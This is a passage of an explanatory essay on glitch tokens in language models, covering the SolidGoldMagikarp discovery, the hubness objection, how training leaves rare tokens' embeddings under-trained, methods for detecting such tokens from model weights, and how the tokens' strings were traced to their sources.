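# Diagnosing Strange Language Model Outputs Linked to Rare Tokens

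## Tokens, embeddings and the discovery of anomalous tokens

Large language models read and write text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. A program called the tokenizer fixes the list of tokens, or vocabulary, usually before the model is trained. Nearly every entry in a vocabulary works as intended, but when a user asks the model to repeat one of the few that don't, it may respond with a different word, an apology for not hearing, or an insult. In early 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described more than a hundred such entries in the vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. People soon began to call these entries glitch tokens.

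Writers use "glitch token" in two ways. *Glitch Tokens*, a topic entry by Raemon and CronoDAS on the web forum LessWrong, defines it as any token that causes anomalous output. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses it for tokens that exist in the vocabulary but were nearly or entirely absent during training. The first definition describes a behaviour and the second a suspected cause, so using them interchangeably assumes that under-training causes the anomalous output, which is the question under study. It is safer to keep "glitch token" for a token that makes a model fail a simple task, and "under-trained token" for one that occurred rarely or never in the training data.

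### How text becomes output

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters (bytes, in GPT-2) and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. In the string "hotel motel", ignoring the space, the pairs "ot", "te" and "el" each occur twice, so the procedure merges the leftmost and adds "ot" to the vocabulary. The words are now split as h-ot-e-l and m-ot-e-l. The second merge joins "ot" and "e" into "ote", and the third joins "ote" and "l" into "otel", which leaves h-otel and m-otel. The vocabulary still contains "ot" and "ote", though neither appears as a token in the encoded string.

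GPT-2's vocabulary grew in this way to 50,257 entries and contains leftover tokens of the same kind. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* pointed to two consecutive entries, " TheNitrome" (42,089) and " TheNitromeFan" (42,090), where the leading space is part of each token. According to the commenter, neither occurs in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Merging alone can leave the shorter token unused, but for the longer one to be missing too, the tokenizer must have been built from different text than the model was trained on.

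The model receives each token as an ID number and looks up the matching row in a table of learned vectors, the input embeddings. Each row holds 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J, an openly available model that uses the same vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" therefore enters as one vector, and if training never shaped that vector, the model can't use the spelling instead because it never receives the letters.

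The model's layers then combine the vectors of the whole prompt into a final vector *h*. Every vocabulary entry *i* also has an output embedding *uᵢ*, and its score is the dot product *zᵢ* = *h* · *uᵢ*. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The number *T* is the temperature. In sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. In greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest score. Suppose two tokens score 5.0 and 4.9 and all others score far less. Sampling at *T* = 1 picks the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time, while greedy decoding picks it every time. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle.

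GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output embeddings, while GPT-J uses two separate tables. The commenter believed that GPT-3 also uses two, but OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings. The difference matters for rare tokens. With separate tables, training doesn't adjust the input embedding of a token that never appears in the training text. But the model still uses the token's output embedding to score it at every step, and training keeps pushing that score down.

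### Failure, fault and trigger

In early 2023, ChatGPT returned "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The wrong word is the *failure*, which an observer can see. The *trigger* is whatever part of the input or running conditions the failure requires. Here it is presumably the token, although the wording of the request might also be part of it. The *fault* is the defect in the data, tokenizer, weights or software that produces the failure, and it isn't visible in the output. Anyone who calls a fault the *root cause* also claims that removing it would prevent the failure and its recurrence. A filter that deleted the string from every prompt would stop the failure without removing the fault.

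Testing for glitch tokens also requires a rule, called the *oracle*, for deciding which outputs count as wrong. Even for a repetition task, this rule is harder to write than it seems, because it has to specify whether a change in capitalization ("Solidgoldmagikarp") or hyphens between the letters count as errors. A stricter oracle yields a longer list of glitch tokens from the same model.

Anomalies in the input and the output need to be diagnosed separately. A rare token in the input may disrupt the answer, in which case the fault may lie in the input embedding or the layers after it. A rare token may also appear in the output when nothing in the prompt called for it, and then the more natural place to look is the scoring of candidate tokens, or whatever shaped that scoring. The transcript alone can mislead about output tokens because a model can build a string from smaller tokens. For example,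 it could produce "otel" as "ot", "e" and "l", so the token IDs are needed to tell which vocabulary entries it used.

### The search that turned up the tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the anomalous tokens by accident while working on a method of prompt generation at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research. The method starts with a chosen completion and searches for the input that makes a model most likely to produce it. The idea came from work on image classifiers, in which a researcher can start with random pixels and adjust them step by step to maximise the network's score for "goldfish". If the resulting picture shows only water, the classifier has learned to detect the goldfish's surroundings instead of the fish.

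Tokens can't be varied smoothly as pixels can, so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted embeddings instead and kept the search near the embeddings of real tokens. This can only work if tokens with related meanings have nearby embeddings. To check, they ran k-means clustering, which assigns every point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Many of the clusters made sense. They then looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, expecting it to be a typical member.

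Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same few tokens, which were unrelated to the clusters. Some were control characters, and others were long strings such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which seldom even belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest. Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that these tokens had the shortest vectors, but this was wrong. They then guessed that many of them were the tokens closest to the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 tokens. This held strikingly well for GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth-closest token, at a distance of 0.063, compared with 1.003 for the average token.

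Web searches for the strings turned up little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about them, and the replies were strange enough to change the project. Because ChatGPT had no temperature setting and was changing from day to day, they switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, for systematic tests. They ran it at temperature zero and used twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string.

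### What the models did

| Behaviour | String in the request | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | various | "I can't hear you." |
| Substituted word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another anomalous string | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Wrong spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Appeal to permissions | various | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
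| Odd humour | "MpServer" | "We are not amused." |

The substitutions are hard to attribute to noise, because some kept letters from the original string and others recurred word for word. Models repeated "InstoreAndOnline" as "Institute" or "Instruction", which share its opening letters, and " Skydragon" as "Dragons". " SolidGoldMagikarp" has no such link to "distribute", but that substitution was stable, and it differed from model to model. In a social-media thread of 2 February 2023, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably gave "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably gave "disperse". An earlier model, code-davinci-002, often gave either, and the user was using such patterns to match tuned models to their base models. A few months later, Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the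 string " davidjl"*, noted that GPT-4 treated that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

Some outputs varied even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should have produced the same output each time. A request to repeat " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several candidates had almost equal scores, so small rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

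To count these tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins ran all 50,257 through davinci-instruct-beta. A pattern match that ignored capitals and quotation marks ruled out all but a few thousand. They then gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of fifty and asked it to repeat each list, which left 374 tokens. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly word fragments that rarely appear alone in ordinary text. ChatGPT returned "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics", but would produce the fragment if prompted differently. Both groups fail the same repetition test, so Rumbelow and Watkins had to separate them by judging how strange they were, and they acknowledged that the category had no clear boundary. It also shifted over time. ChatGPT first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", a couple of weeks later as "406", and after that stopped at the opening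 quotation mark. By 14 February 2023 the problem appeared to be gone from ChatGPT, but the older GPT-3 models still showed it.

The catalogue also records unrequested tokens in the models' output. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) estimated that about 15% of many thousands of completions included " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer". The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" recurred less often. The models could repeat " newcom" on request, so it is not a glitch token by the repetition test, and GPT-2 and GPT-J did not produce it in response to the same strings. However, every one of those prompts contained an anomalous string, so " newcom" may have appeared in reaction to that string. The same is true of "SpaceEngineers", which appeared in answers about several other tokens. Testing whether these tokens also appear without an anomalous input would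 require prompts free of rare tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a possible, partial explanation. Many of the strings looked like fragments of shop websites, game logs and Reddit threads. Such text may have been used to build the tokenizer but left out of the more carefully selected training data, so the model would have had very little training on these tokens. They thought this might also explain why the tokens were near the centroid, but admitted they had no good argument for it.

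### Does closeness to the centre mean anything?

One commenter on the discovery relayed a colleague's view that the whole thing looked like "an instance of hubness", a term from the study of nearest neighbours. Hubness concerns how often each point in a set appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other points. These counts are fairly even in low dimensions, but Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed in *Hubs in Space* that they become lopsided as dimensions are added, until a few points, the hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. For 10,000 uniformly random points and *k* = 5, the skewness of the counts (zero for a symmetric distribution) was 0.121 in three dimensions and 5.445 in a hundred. Skewness also tended to increase with the number of dimensions across fifty real data sets, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

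Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. *Looking Through the Glass Ceiling* (2010), a paper on measures of musical similarity, cites earlier work reporting that high-dimensional points mostly lie in a shell around the centre, and that any points remaining near the centre become extreme hubs. That earlier work used simple synthetic data, but *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) warns that hubs may also arise in language models when researchers compare vocabulary entries by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which Rumbelow and Watkins used to measure distance from their cluster centres.

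The objection seriously weakens the first clue. A token near the middle of the cloud will be the nearest neighbour of many cluster centres whatever it means, so its repeated appearance there is no evidence that it is related to those clusters. Rumbelow and Watkins saw the same effect when they listed the tokens closest to " newcom". The list included suspiciously many anomalous tokens, but they then got much the same result for nearly every other token they tried. They accepted the hubness explanation when a reader suggested it. In *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, a literary scholar's account of the episode, Shoemaker (2025) finds this line of comment the most compelling and raises the possibility that the tokens' apparent similarity to everything else is partly an artefact of the experimental design.

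Hubness explains why a central point looks close to everything, but not how the point became central or why the central points are these particular strings. Random geometry makes the GPT-J figures harder to explain, because the distances of random points from their common centre become more similar as dimensions increase. Chance would not leave a group of tokens at a sixteenth of the average distance, so something in how the model was made either put them there or never moved them away.

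*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) gives another reason position could matter, unrelated to neighbour counts. If a token's output embedding lies strictly inside the cloud, it is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings. Its score *h* · *u* is then the same weighted average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Some other token therefore always scores higher, whatever *h* is, and greedy decoding can never select the interior one. The software used could not check directly which tokens are interior, so the study drew 3 million random directions for *h* and recorded which GPT-J token scored highest in each. About 1% of the vocabulary, 510 tokens, never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 "truly weird" tokens (64%). In a control run with random embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

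The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, but it does not establish that the tokens are interior. Of the first 93 entries in the vocabulary, which are letters, digits and common punctuation, 72 also never won. Models write those characters all the time, so the vectors inside a working model evidently do not point in random directions. The proof also concerns output embeddings, and GPT-J has a separate input table, so the count is relevant to the proof only if the author used the output vectors. Even a sound proof would show only that a model cannot produce the token. The model could still spell the string from smaller pieces, and the proof would not explain why a model would respond with an insult.

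A comparison across models further weakens the link between position and failure. Rumbelow and Watkins gave GPT-2 and GPT-J three examples of correct repetition, then a string to repeat. They tested 85 anomalous tokens, 100 ordinary words and 100 nonsense strings.

| Model | Where the anomalous tokens tend to lie | Anomalous tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
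| GPT2-small | nearest the centroid | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-J | nearest the centroid | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100% | 100% |
| GPT2-xl | farthest from the centroid | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98% | 94% |

In GPT2-xl, the tokens closest to the centroid are everyday ones such as " It" and " That", while the junk tokens lie farthest out. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid may hinder repetition, and the three models' repetition rates are consistent with that. But three models are a small sample, and they also differ in size and training. GPT2-small, which uses a single embedding table for input and output, did no better than GPT-J, which counts against one reader's suggestion that GPT-J did poorly because its tables are separate.

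The nonsense strings are the most useful control. They are as meaningless as "EStreamFrame", but the tokenizer has no single entry for a random string and must build it from short, familiar pieces. All three models copied these strings far more reliably than the anomalous tokens, so unfamiliar spelling cannot explain the failures. The problem comes from the single vocabulary entry, and it halved the success rate in GPT2-xl, where the anomalous tokens were as far from the centre as they could be.

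## The view that the token was barely trained

The most widely held explanation of glitch tokens is that developers built the tokenizer from text in which a string was common, then trained the model on text in which it hardly occurs. Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively suggested this in 2023, based mainly on what the strings looked like. The case is stronger now because the mathematics of training predicts what should happen to the embeddings of a token absent from the training text, and researchers have found tokens with such embeddings in a wide range of models.

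A token can also be absent from the training data even when its string is common. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has one entry for "Infrastructure" and another for "rastructure". The fragment is left over from merging, like "ote" in "otel", so the model almost never receives it as a token. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among that model's glitch tokens. This account therefore depends on how often the token's ID occurs in training, which can be far less often than its string does.

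### What training does to an absent token

At each position in the training text, the model gives every vocabulary entry a probability. The loss is ℓ = −log *p* for the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Differentiating the probability formula given earlier, with *T* = 1, shows how the loss depends on each score:

∂ℓ/∂*zᵢ* = *pᵢ* − *yᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for every other token. Since *zᵢ* = *h* · *uᵢ*, the gradient for the output embedding *uᵢ* is (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)*h*. When token *i* comes next, training moves *uᵢ* towards *h*. Otherwise, it moves *uᵢ* away from *h*, in proportion to the probability the model gave to *i*.

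An absent token *j* never comes next, so training only ever pushes it. With learning rate η, each step of plain gradient descent is

*uⱼ* ← *uⱼ* − η *pⱼ* *h*

and the token's score for that same *h* falls by η *pⱼ* |*h*|². Over the whole of training, the output embedding moves by −η Σ *pⱼ* *h*, summed over every position. The vectors *h* vary from one context to the next but have a non-zero average, and this average dominates the sum. Early in training all tokens have similar probabilities, so every absent token moves by nearly the same amount in the same direction, away from the average *h*. Absent tokens should therefore end up with output embeddings that point roughly the same way.

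Two studies of output embeddings support parts of this derivation. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that the logarithm of a token's average output probability varies roughly linearly along a common direction in the table. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tested the push directly by switching off parts of the gradient for rare tokens during training. Perplexity on rare tokens, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, was almost ten times as high with the push away from the contexts of common tokens left on as with it switched off.

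In plain gradient descent, the push weakens as it lowers *pⱼ*, because it is multiplied by *pⱼ*. But most language models train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each update by a running average of the recent gradient sizes for that weight, so a tiny but constant push can still produce a large step. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analyzed the extreme case of an optimizer that uses only the sign of the gradient, in a simplified model where each token has one adjustable score and context has no effect. There, the score of a token that never occurs falls by exactly η at every step, however low it already is.

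Tokens that occur only rarely also end up with probabilities that are too low. Just after such a token appears, the running average is at its largest, so it shrinks the upward correction. The average then decays during the long gap before the next appearance, which makes the downward steps larger. Kar calculated the result for RMSProp, a relative of Adam, with a common smoothing setting (β₂ = 0.95) and batches of 4,096 tokens. If its appearances were evenly spaced, a token that makes up 1.2 in every million would settle at about 3% of its true probability. In simulations with random gaps, the bias for the rarest tokens was even larger. Larger batches help, since making them a thousand times larger limits the same error to tokens a thousand times rarer.

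Input embeddings behave differently when the model keeps them in a separate table. The loss at a given step depends only on the input embeddings of tokens in the text being processed, so an absent token's input embedding *eⱼ* has a gradient of exactly zero. The one thing that can change it is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step:

*eⱼ* ← (1 − ηλ) *eⱼ*

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps leave about 5% of the vector's original length. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random initial value. Even a single appearance in training changes the vector little. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the input embedding of a token seen once accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth of the gradient signal of a token seen about a million times, although the exact ratio depends on how much individual gradients are assumed to vary in size.

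The OLMo models, whose training data is public, help test the role of weight decay. Land and Bartolo found that untrained tokens had input embeddings near zero in version 1.7, which applied weight decay to the embeddings, but not in version 1, which did not. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affects only the weights used in the current training step, so it does not shrink the embeddings of absent tokens. The untrained tokens in these models had input embeddings that were short but not near zero.

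The derivation also suggests why anomalous tokens cluster near GPT-J's centroid, which Rumbelow and Watkins could not explain. Vectors that training never moved from small starting values, or that weight decay shrank towards zero, will lie close together. If the other input embeddings average to roughly zero, the centroid will be near them. This argument does not apply to GPT-2, because it uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so the downward push moves the input vectors too. The argument also does not explain the difference between GPT2-small and GPT2-xl.

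### Why repetition fails

To repeat a token, the model has to identify it in the prompt and then give it the highest score. Lack of training interferes with both steps.

The model struggles to identify a barely trained token because the input embedding gives it almost no information it can use. With strong weight decay, all tokens absent from the training data end up with nearly the same short vector. Without weight decay, each has its own random vector, but the model has not learned to connect that vector with a spelling or a meaning. Land and Bartolo saw what looks like this problem in OpenAI's models before GPT-4o. Given strings such as "useRalative" and "$PostalCodesNL", the models often wrote something else and then could not tell the input from their own incorrect copy.

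Even if the model identified the token, the token's output embedding would make it hard to produce. If only one other token is a serious competitor, a probability below 1% means that the token's score is at least 4.6 lower than the competitor's, because *e*^4.6 is about 99. Many thousands of training updates that lower the score could easily produce a gap that large, and greedy decoding would fail to output the token at a much smaller gap.

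The two obstacles can occur separately. AI21's Jamba v0.1 model has a special token that marks the start of a text. The token's embeddings show that it was present in training, but the model never had to predict it because it always comes first. When Land and Bartolo prompted Jamba to repeat the token, the highest probability the model gave it was about 10⁻⁸, so a well-trained input embedding was evidently not enough for the model to output it.

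The account also predicts the result of the nonsense-string control described earlier, since the tokenizer builds random strings from well-trained pieces.

### Detecting under-trained tokens from the weights

Training data for most models is secret, so outsiders cannot count how often each token occurred. Land and Bartolo instead looked for the traces that the derivation predicts. They start with the tokenizer alone, decoding each token into a string, encoding the string again, and checking whether the original ID comes back. If it does not, they call the token unreachable, because ordinary text can never produce it. They also set aside tokens that contain only some of the bytes that encode a character in UTF-8, because such tokens cannot be written into a test prompt.

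The remaining tokens are ranked by an indicator that depends on the model's design. If the input table is separate, the indicator is the length of the input embedding, |*eᵢ*|, and the shortest vectors are the most suspicious. If input and output share a table, this doesn't work, because the output pushes have moved every row. Land and Bartolo then start from a reference set of tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training. These may be placeholders that the developers reserved for later use, table rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, or byte values that valid UTF-8 never uses. They average the output embeddings of this set to get *u*_ref, and measure each token's cosine distance from it:

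*Cᵢ* = 1 − (*uᵢ* · *u*_ref) / (|*uᵢ*| |*u*_ref|)

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles. A small distance means the token moved in the same direction as the tokens known to be unused.

Training can shift all the embeddings in a common direction, including those of frequent tokens. Adding the same vector to every output embedding changes all scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but it makes every cosine distance smaller. Land and Bartolo tried to remove the shift by subtracting the average embedding or the main direction of variation. Neither correction gave consistently better results across seven models, so they used the version without one.

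In the last step, Land and Bartolo test the model's behaviour on the 2% of the vocabulary that ranks as most suspicious. They put each token into three prompts. One presents a device that copies its input exactly, with many identical examples. Another imitates an assistant that begins each answer by repeating the phrase it was asked about. The third repeats the token many times. The model generates three tokens for each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the tested token's highest probability at any of these positions. If it stays below 1% in all three prompts, they count the token as confirmed.

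This is a strict standard, since a single success is enough for a token to pass. Land and Bartolo accept that the test misses some tokens that cause trouble in ordinary use, and that it sometimes fails for other reasons, such as when a model persistently translates a foreign word into English. It also measures only whether the model can write the token, so an evasive reply and an insult would both count as failures to repeat it.

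Land and Bartolo used OLMo v1.7 to compare the indicators with real token counts. All the indicators correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training data, across ten orders of magnitude. They also ran the behavioural test on nearly the whole vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of these were among the 993 that the indicator had ranked as most suspicious. Testing only that 2% of the vocabulary would have caught 92% of the failures, and every token with the very lowest indicator values failed. This is the best evidence for the account, because it links exposure, weights and behaviour in one model. For most other models, the evidence that a token that failed the test was rare in training comes only from its embedding.

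### Counts across models

Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in all 24 models in their main results. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, though some models fell outside that range.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed of tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 of 999 | 0.13% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 of 999 | 0.20% |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 | 0.40% |
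| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, built from the model's training data | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 175 of 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | extension of a GPT-4 tokenizer | 556 of 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | extension of a GPT-4 tokenizer | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | shared with Gemma 7B | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | shared with Gemma 2B | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |

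The percentages for Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2B are probably too low. More than four-fifths of the Qwen1.5 tokens tested failed, which suggests that testing beyond the 2% cutoff would have found more.

Models that share a tokenizer make the most useful comparison, because the vocabulary stays the same while the training data changes. GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, which its developers also used to build its tokenizer, and it has almost no under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has more than seventeen times as many. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer, and both have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as under-trained in both, but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the differences are in the direction we would expect if a mismatch between the tokenizer's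 data and the model's data leaves tokens under-trained.

Leftover fragments of longer merges turn up across many vocabularies, as do single bytes and special tokens that developers reserved and never used. Other groups reflect choices made for a particular model:

- GPT-2 appears never to have trained on most control characters, including the tab and the carriage return. Land and Bartolo suspect that the training text and the text users type were cleaned in different ways.
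- Mistral's models have entries for runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return.
- Qwen includes Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal text.
- In Command R and R+, more than 1,400 emoji that the developers added by hand are unreachable, and their embeddings show no sign of training.

The method also gave useful predictions for models whose weights are secret. Anthropic had published a tokenizer for Claude 2, and Land and Bartolo searched it for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum". Claude 2.1 failed to copy some of these strings. The Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer, had no trouble with them. This is what we would expect if the fault lay in particular vocabulary entries, since a general weakness with odd strings would not obviously disappear when the vocabulary changed.

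### Tracing the strings to their sources

If the account is right, we should be able to find text that explains why each string became a token. *Glitch Tokens and Where They Came From*, a LessWrong post, looked for such text for every GPT-2 glitch token that earlier work had left unidentified. Its author tokenized all 20,610 files of OpenWebText, recorded which tokens occurred in each, and searched for the surrounding text. He or she found a likely source for every token except "?????-" and "?????-?????-".

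| Token | Files containing it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| "EStreamFrame" | 0 | a Python library for the Steam game store |
| "catentry" | 4 | inventory listings |
| "UCHIJ" | 5 | crash logs from modified versions of Minecraft |
| "@#&" | 25 | a script for a Minecraft add-on |
| "cffff" | 156 | colour codes in World of Warcraft chat logs |

The distribution of "@#&" shows how little text is needed. In 24 of its 25 files, it appears one to four times as a censored swear word. The remaining file contains about 3,300 copies. An even longer chain came from a text-encoding error that turns ordinary characters into the pair "ÃÂ". GPT-2 has separate tokens for runs of this error up to 64 characters long. The companion post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that every example of the longest run in OpenWebText came from archive.org, where a single page had 200,000 characters of it.

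Most of the documented glitch tokens were rare in OpenWebText, and most of the rare tokens tested in GPT-2 behaved as glitch tokens. But OpenWebText only approximates GPT-2's training data, so a token that is missing from it may still have appeared in training. The token "assetsadobe" is missing, yet GPT-2 nearly always continues it with the web address of a photograph on nature.org. "EStream" is also missing, and GPT-2 always continued it as "EStreamControl". GPT-2 probably learned these continuations from training text that contained the tokens. The tokens were probably concentrated in a few repetitive documents, so the model learned only one context for each.

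Merge fragments are rare for a different reason. The token " practition" puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins because it comes from a common word. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* points out that " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, which occur in 9,942 and 14,646 files. The fragment occurs in only 13, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines. In "practitionerr", for example, the tokenizer merges the final letters into "err" before it can form " practitioner", because it learned the "err" merge earlier. The tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also contain the fragment, so it isn't a quirk of GPT-2's data.

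The order of the token IDs is a further clue, because byte-pair encoding numbers tokens as it creates them. "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" have the consecutive IDs 40,240 to 40,242, which suggests that the shorter strings rarely appeared outside the longest one, so each merge led directly to the next. The clue only works for fragments that were merged into a single longer token. " practition", which was merged into two words, has the ID 17,629, thousands of places before either of them.

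Land and Bartolo could trace tokens in StarCoder2, an open code model, to specific documents because its developers published the data used to train its tokenizer. Several long tokens came from a single document that demonstrates the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating a misspelled "Lorem ipsum". Several tokens in Swiss German dialect came from a program file with solutions to a word game.

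Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, looked for the same pattern systematically. They examined the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary in three code models. In StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens were full or partial names of variables and functions, while in Qwen2.5 Coder 93% were non-Latin words or characters. They also trained their own tokenizer on 36,052 files of code and recorded how many repositories (separate software projects) contained each merge. Most of the merges found in only a few repositories had embeddings that later looked under-trained. Some of these merges came very early, including fragments of "PHPFHIRConstants", from one project, which appeared within the first 5,000.

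Chizhov and colleagues then changed the rule for choosing merges. The new rule picks the pair with the highest *F* · log *R* · *L*, where *F* is the pair's frequency, *R* is the number of repositories that contain it, and *L* is the number of programming languages. The ordinary rule uses *F* alone. A pair found in only one repository scores zero under the new rule, because log 1 = 0. For each rule, they trained a small model with 100 million parameters and ran Land and Bartolo's test on 646 suspicious tokens. 640 tokens failed under the ordinary rule and 44 failed under the new one.

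This is more persuasive than tracing alone, since it changes the suspected cause and the predicted effect follows. The ordinary tokenizer's true total may be higher, because nearly every token tested failed. But the models are small and cover only code, and the test again measures whether a model can write a token. The remaining 44 were mainly unavoidable parts of common words, such as "trieve" from "retrieve", so spreading merges over more sources does not eliminate leftovers.

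*MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence about the last part of a vocabulary. It compares two tokenizers for Indian languages that share their first 180,000 entries. One fills the last 20,000 places with word fragments, as is usual, and the other with common phrases of several words. The embeddings closest to those of deliberately unused tokens included more from the last 20,000 places in the ordinary tokenizer than in the phrase-based one. Rana and colleagues did not prompt the models with these tokens, so the result concerns only embeddings.

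### What low exposure leaves unexplained

Low exposure explains why a model fails on a token, but explains little about how it fails. " SolidGoldMagikarp", "InstoreAndOnline" and "EStreamFrame" all have a count of zero in OpenWebText, yet the GPT-3 models answered them with "distribute", "Institute" and "SpaceEngineers" respectively. A leftover random vector could explain a stable but arbitrary substitution, because each token would enter the model with its own meaningless value. But "Institute" shares its opening letters with "InstoreAndOnline", and an embedding that training never touched holds no information about spelling. GPT-3's input embedding for "InstoreAndOnline" must therefore have picked up something during training, if only from a few examples, and the same probably applies to other tokens whose substitutes are related to the original string. The gradient derivation cannot predict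 what a token will pick up from so few examples.

Rarity also predicts failure imperfectly. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that GPT-2 mishandled "ortunately", which occurs in 14 files, but coped with " volunte", which occurs in 34, so a few dozen files may be enough. But *Glitch Tokens and Where They Came From* also lists ".[" as a glitch token, and it occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in Wikipedia references. The author proposes that failure depends on how often a token occurs in a given context. If a token doesn't help the model predict the words that follow, the model learns to ignore it, and then has nothing to work with when asked about it. This would explain both rare tokens and ".[", but the evidence consists of examples of GPT-2's output, and the author had not yet measured what happens inside the model. If the idea is right, under-training is only one way for a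 token to become uninformative. The results also depend on the choice of test. Tang and colleagues, who also ask models to spell each token and count its characters, flag 17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B.

Model size also complicates this view. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed about four times as many tokens in the smaller model. They also confirmed 306 in Command R (35 billion parameters) but only 75 in Command R+ (104 billion). If each pair trained on similar data, the larger models learned more from the same few examples. Differences in the amount of training data could also explain the gap, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the counts alone.

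Tokens that a model writes unprompted are the hardest for this account to explain. Every training step lowers an absent token's score, so the model should write it less often than any other. The derivation allows one narrow exception. If an unusual prompt produced an *h* that pointed away from the average, the scores of all the absent tokens would rise together, and one might score highest. Something like this may have happened when Land and Bartolo gave Mistral's large model lists of strings to copy and it occasionally answered with internal control tokens. However, those prompts contained suspected under-trained tokens, which may have caused the output.

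Tokens that appear regularly in ordinary answers are more likely to have had too much training of some kind than too little. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) breaks the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B into directions and ranks them by how much of the table's variation each one carries. Some groups of ethically troubling words dominate the leading directions. The paper takes this as a sign that those words were over-represented in training, the opposite of what it assumes for glitch tokens. This inference from the weights does not show that the model writes the words unprompted, but it does suggest that an unwanted token in the output need not have the same cause as an unreadable token in the input. For example, the fragment " newcom" is a merge leftover and should have been among the tokens that a GPT-3 model was least likely to write, yet it appeared repeatedly in the completions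 that Rumbelow and Watkins collected.

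## The view that behaviour, not training exposure, marks the fault

Other researchers define a glitch token by what the model does with it and leave its training history out of the definition. Most of them accept that under-training is a common cause, but their tests can also catch tokens that a model saw often and still mishandles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, gave this approach a formal definition. They record a 1 each time a model gives the expected answer about token *t* and a 0 each time it doesn't, then add up the results over all tasks *s* and prompts *p*:

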